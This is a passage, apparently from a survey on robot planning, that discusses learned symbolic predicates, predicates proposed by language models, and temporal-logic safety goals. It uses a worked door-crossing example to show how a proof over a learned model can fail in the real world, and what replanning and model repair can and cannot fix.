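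| Silver and colleagues | Demonstrations and candidate predicates | Predicates, operators and samplers | Largely, because the candidates are symbolic expressions |

### Predicates proposed by language models

Silver and colleagues' method can only choose among the candidate predicates it receives. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) argues that a fixed list of candidates limits such methods in complicated environments, whether the list comes from a program generator or a large pretrained model. Its method learns the predicates as neural functions, which makes them somewhat harder to read.

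Other recent systems use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to suggest predicates. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), the model receives a record of a successful run and proposes predicates that might help with planning. A program then searches for the best subset. A subset scores higher if it leads to plans that resemble successful demonstrations, and if the planner finds them with less computation. The system can evaluate the predicates from a list of object features, so it doesn't have to recognise them in images.

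*SkillWrapper* (2025) addresses the same problem as Konidaris and colleagues, with skills whose inner workings are unknown. It derives conditions under which planning with a learned model is sound (its plans work) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists). The system uses these conditions to guide a pretrained model in inventing predicates. It needs no predicates, operators or practice tasks from the user, and produces operators that people can read and ordinary planners can use. Its developers tested it in simulation and on real robots.

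*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns skills as well as symbols from raw demonstrations. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) combines neural predicates with pretrained models.

A predicate with an English name is easier to use in a formula, but the name may not match what the predicate detects. A classifier called "path clear" might detect good lighting and still score well if the path was clear in every well-lit demonstration. Selecting predicates by a score based on successful runs may also discard some that matter for safety. If nobody in the demonstrations went near a wet floor, "the floor is wet" doesn't help the planner reproduce those demonstrations.

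### Temporal goals over learned symbols

To plan for F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, the robot needs to know when a, b and c are true, but the learned symbols may not include them. Konidaris and colleagues' symbols separate states only where the difference affects which skills can start. If c is a wet patch and the robot's skills work equally well on wet and dry floors, nothing leads the program to create a symbol for c. The user then has to supply a detector for c, which may give false alarms or miss wet patches.

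An operator describes only the states before and after a skill, so it can miss a visit to c even if the detector for c is perfect. Suppose the robot drives through c while executing the skill that takes it from a to b. The symbolic trace contains only a and then b, so it satisfies G ¬c even though the robot violated the formula on the way. To fix this, the learner can check for c throughout every practice run and add "c has occurred" to the skill's effects. The planner can then require this fact to stay false, as Plan4Past does with its stored facts.

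A proof about the plan also depends on the learned preconditions. Suppose the robot has two skills. *Approach* takes the robot to a and stops it 0 to 10 centimetres from a mark on the floor, with every distance equally likely. *Cross* takes it from there to b if it starts within 8 centimetres of the mark. If the robot starts further away, it clips the door frame and rolls into c.

The robot practises *cross* ten times after *approach* and happens to start within 8 centimetres every time, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Since the classifier has seen no failures near the mark, it puts the limit at 11 centimetres. The planner now checks whether *cross* can always follow *approach*:

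- In the learned model, [0, 10] ⊆ [0, 11], so the plan is certain to succeed.
- In the real building, the limit is 8 centimetres, and [0, 10] is not contained in [0, 8].

The planner has proved that the plan satisfies the formula, but the robot still rolls into c one time in five. The proof is valid for the learned model, which treats *cross* as safe from up to 11 centimetres away, but in the real building *cross* is not always safe within that range.

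Probabilistic symbols help if the data contain some failures. After 100 practice runs, about 20 of them failures, the classifier should place the limit near 8 centimetres, and the model would give the plan about a 0.8 chance of success. After only ten runs, all without failures, the classifier may still be confident and wrong. The conversion to PPDDL can also hide smaller risks. In the *Treasure Game*, the program treated a skill as certain to start if its estimated chance of being able to start was above 95 per cent. If each of 42 skills in a plan has an independent 4 per cent chance of failing to start, the robot completes the plan only 18 per cent of the time, but the model could give the plan a success probability of 1.

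Anathema also checked its state and made a new plan after every skill. With the correct limit, this solves the problem at the door. If the robot stops 9 centimetres from the mark, it can repeat *approach* until it is close enough, and it eventually reaches b with probability 1. With the wrong limit, the robot does not repeat *approach*, and by the time it makes a new plan it is already in c. Replanning can also repeat a mistake. If the bottle has disappeared from the cupboard, the symbols stay the same after each failed attempt, so the new plan is to try picking it up again.

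The robot can repair the model by adding the failure to its data and retraining the classifier. Pasula and colleagues suggest something similar for cases that their rules handle badly. This works for the door if somebody can put the robot back at the start, but the first failure has already violated G ¬c. It would not work for the household robot if its data left out the battery level, because a charged robot and a nearly flat one would look the same in the data. Repair may also change the symbols, and then the user has to check that her formula still means what she intended and rerun the proof.

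A more cautious learner would allow *cross* only from distances at which it has already succeeded. If its furthest successful start was 7.5 centimetres from the mark, the robot would repeat *approach* whenever it stopped further away. It would then not cross from some safe distances between 7.5 and 8 centimetres. It would also still need practice runs that could end in c, unless it practised in a simulator or with someone ready to stop it.
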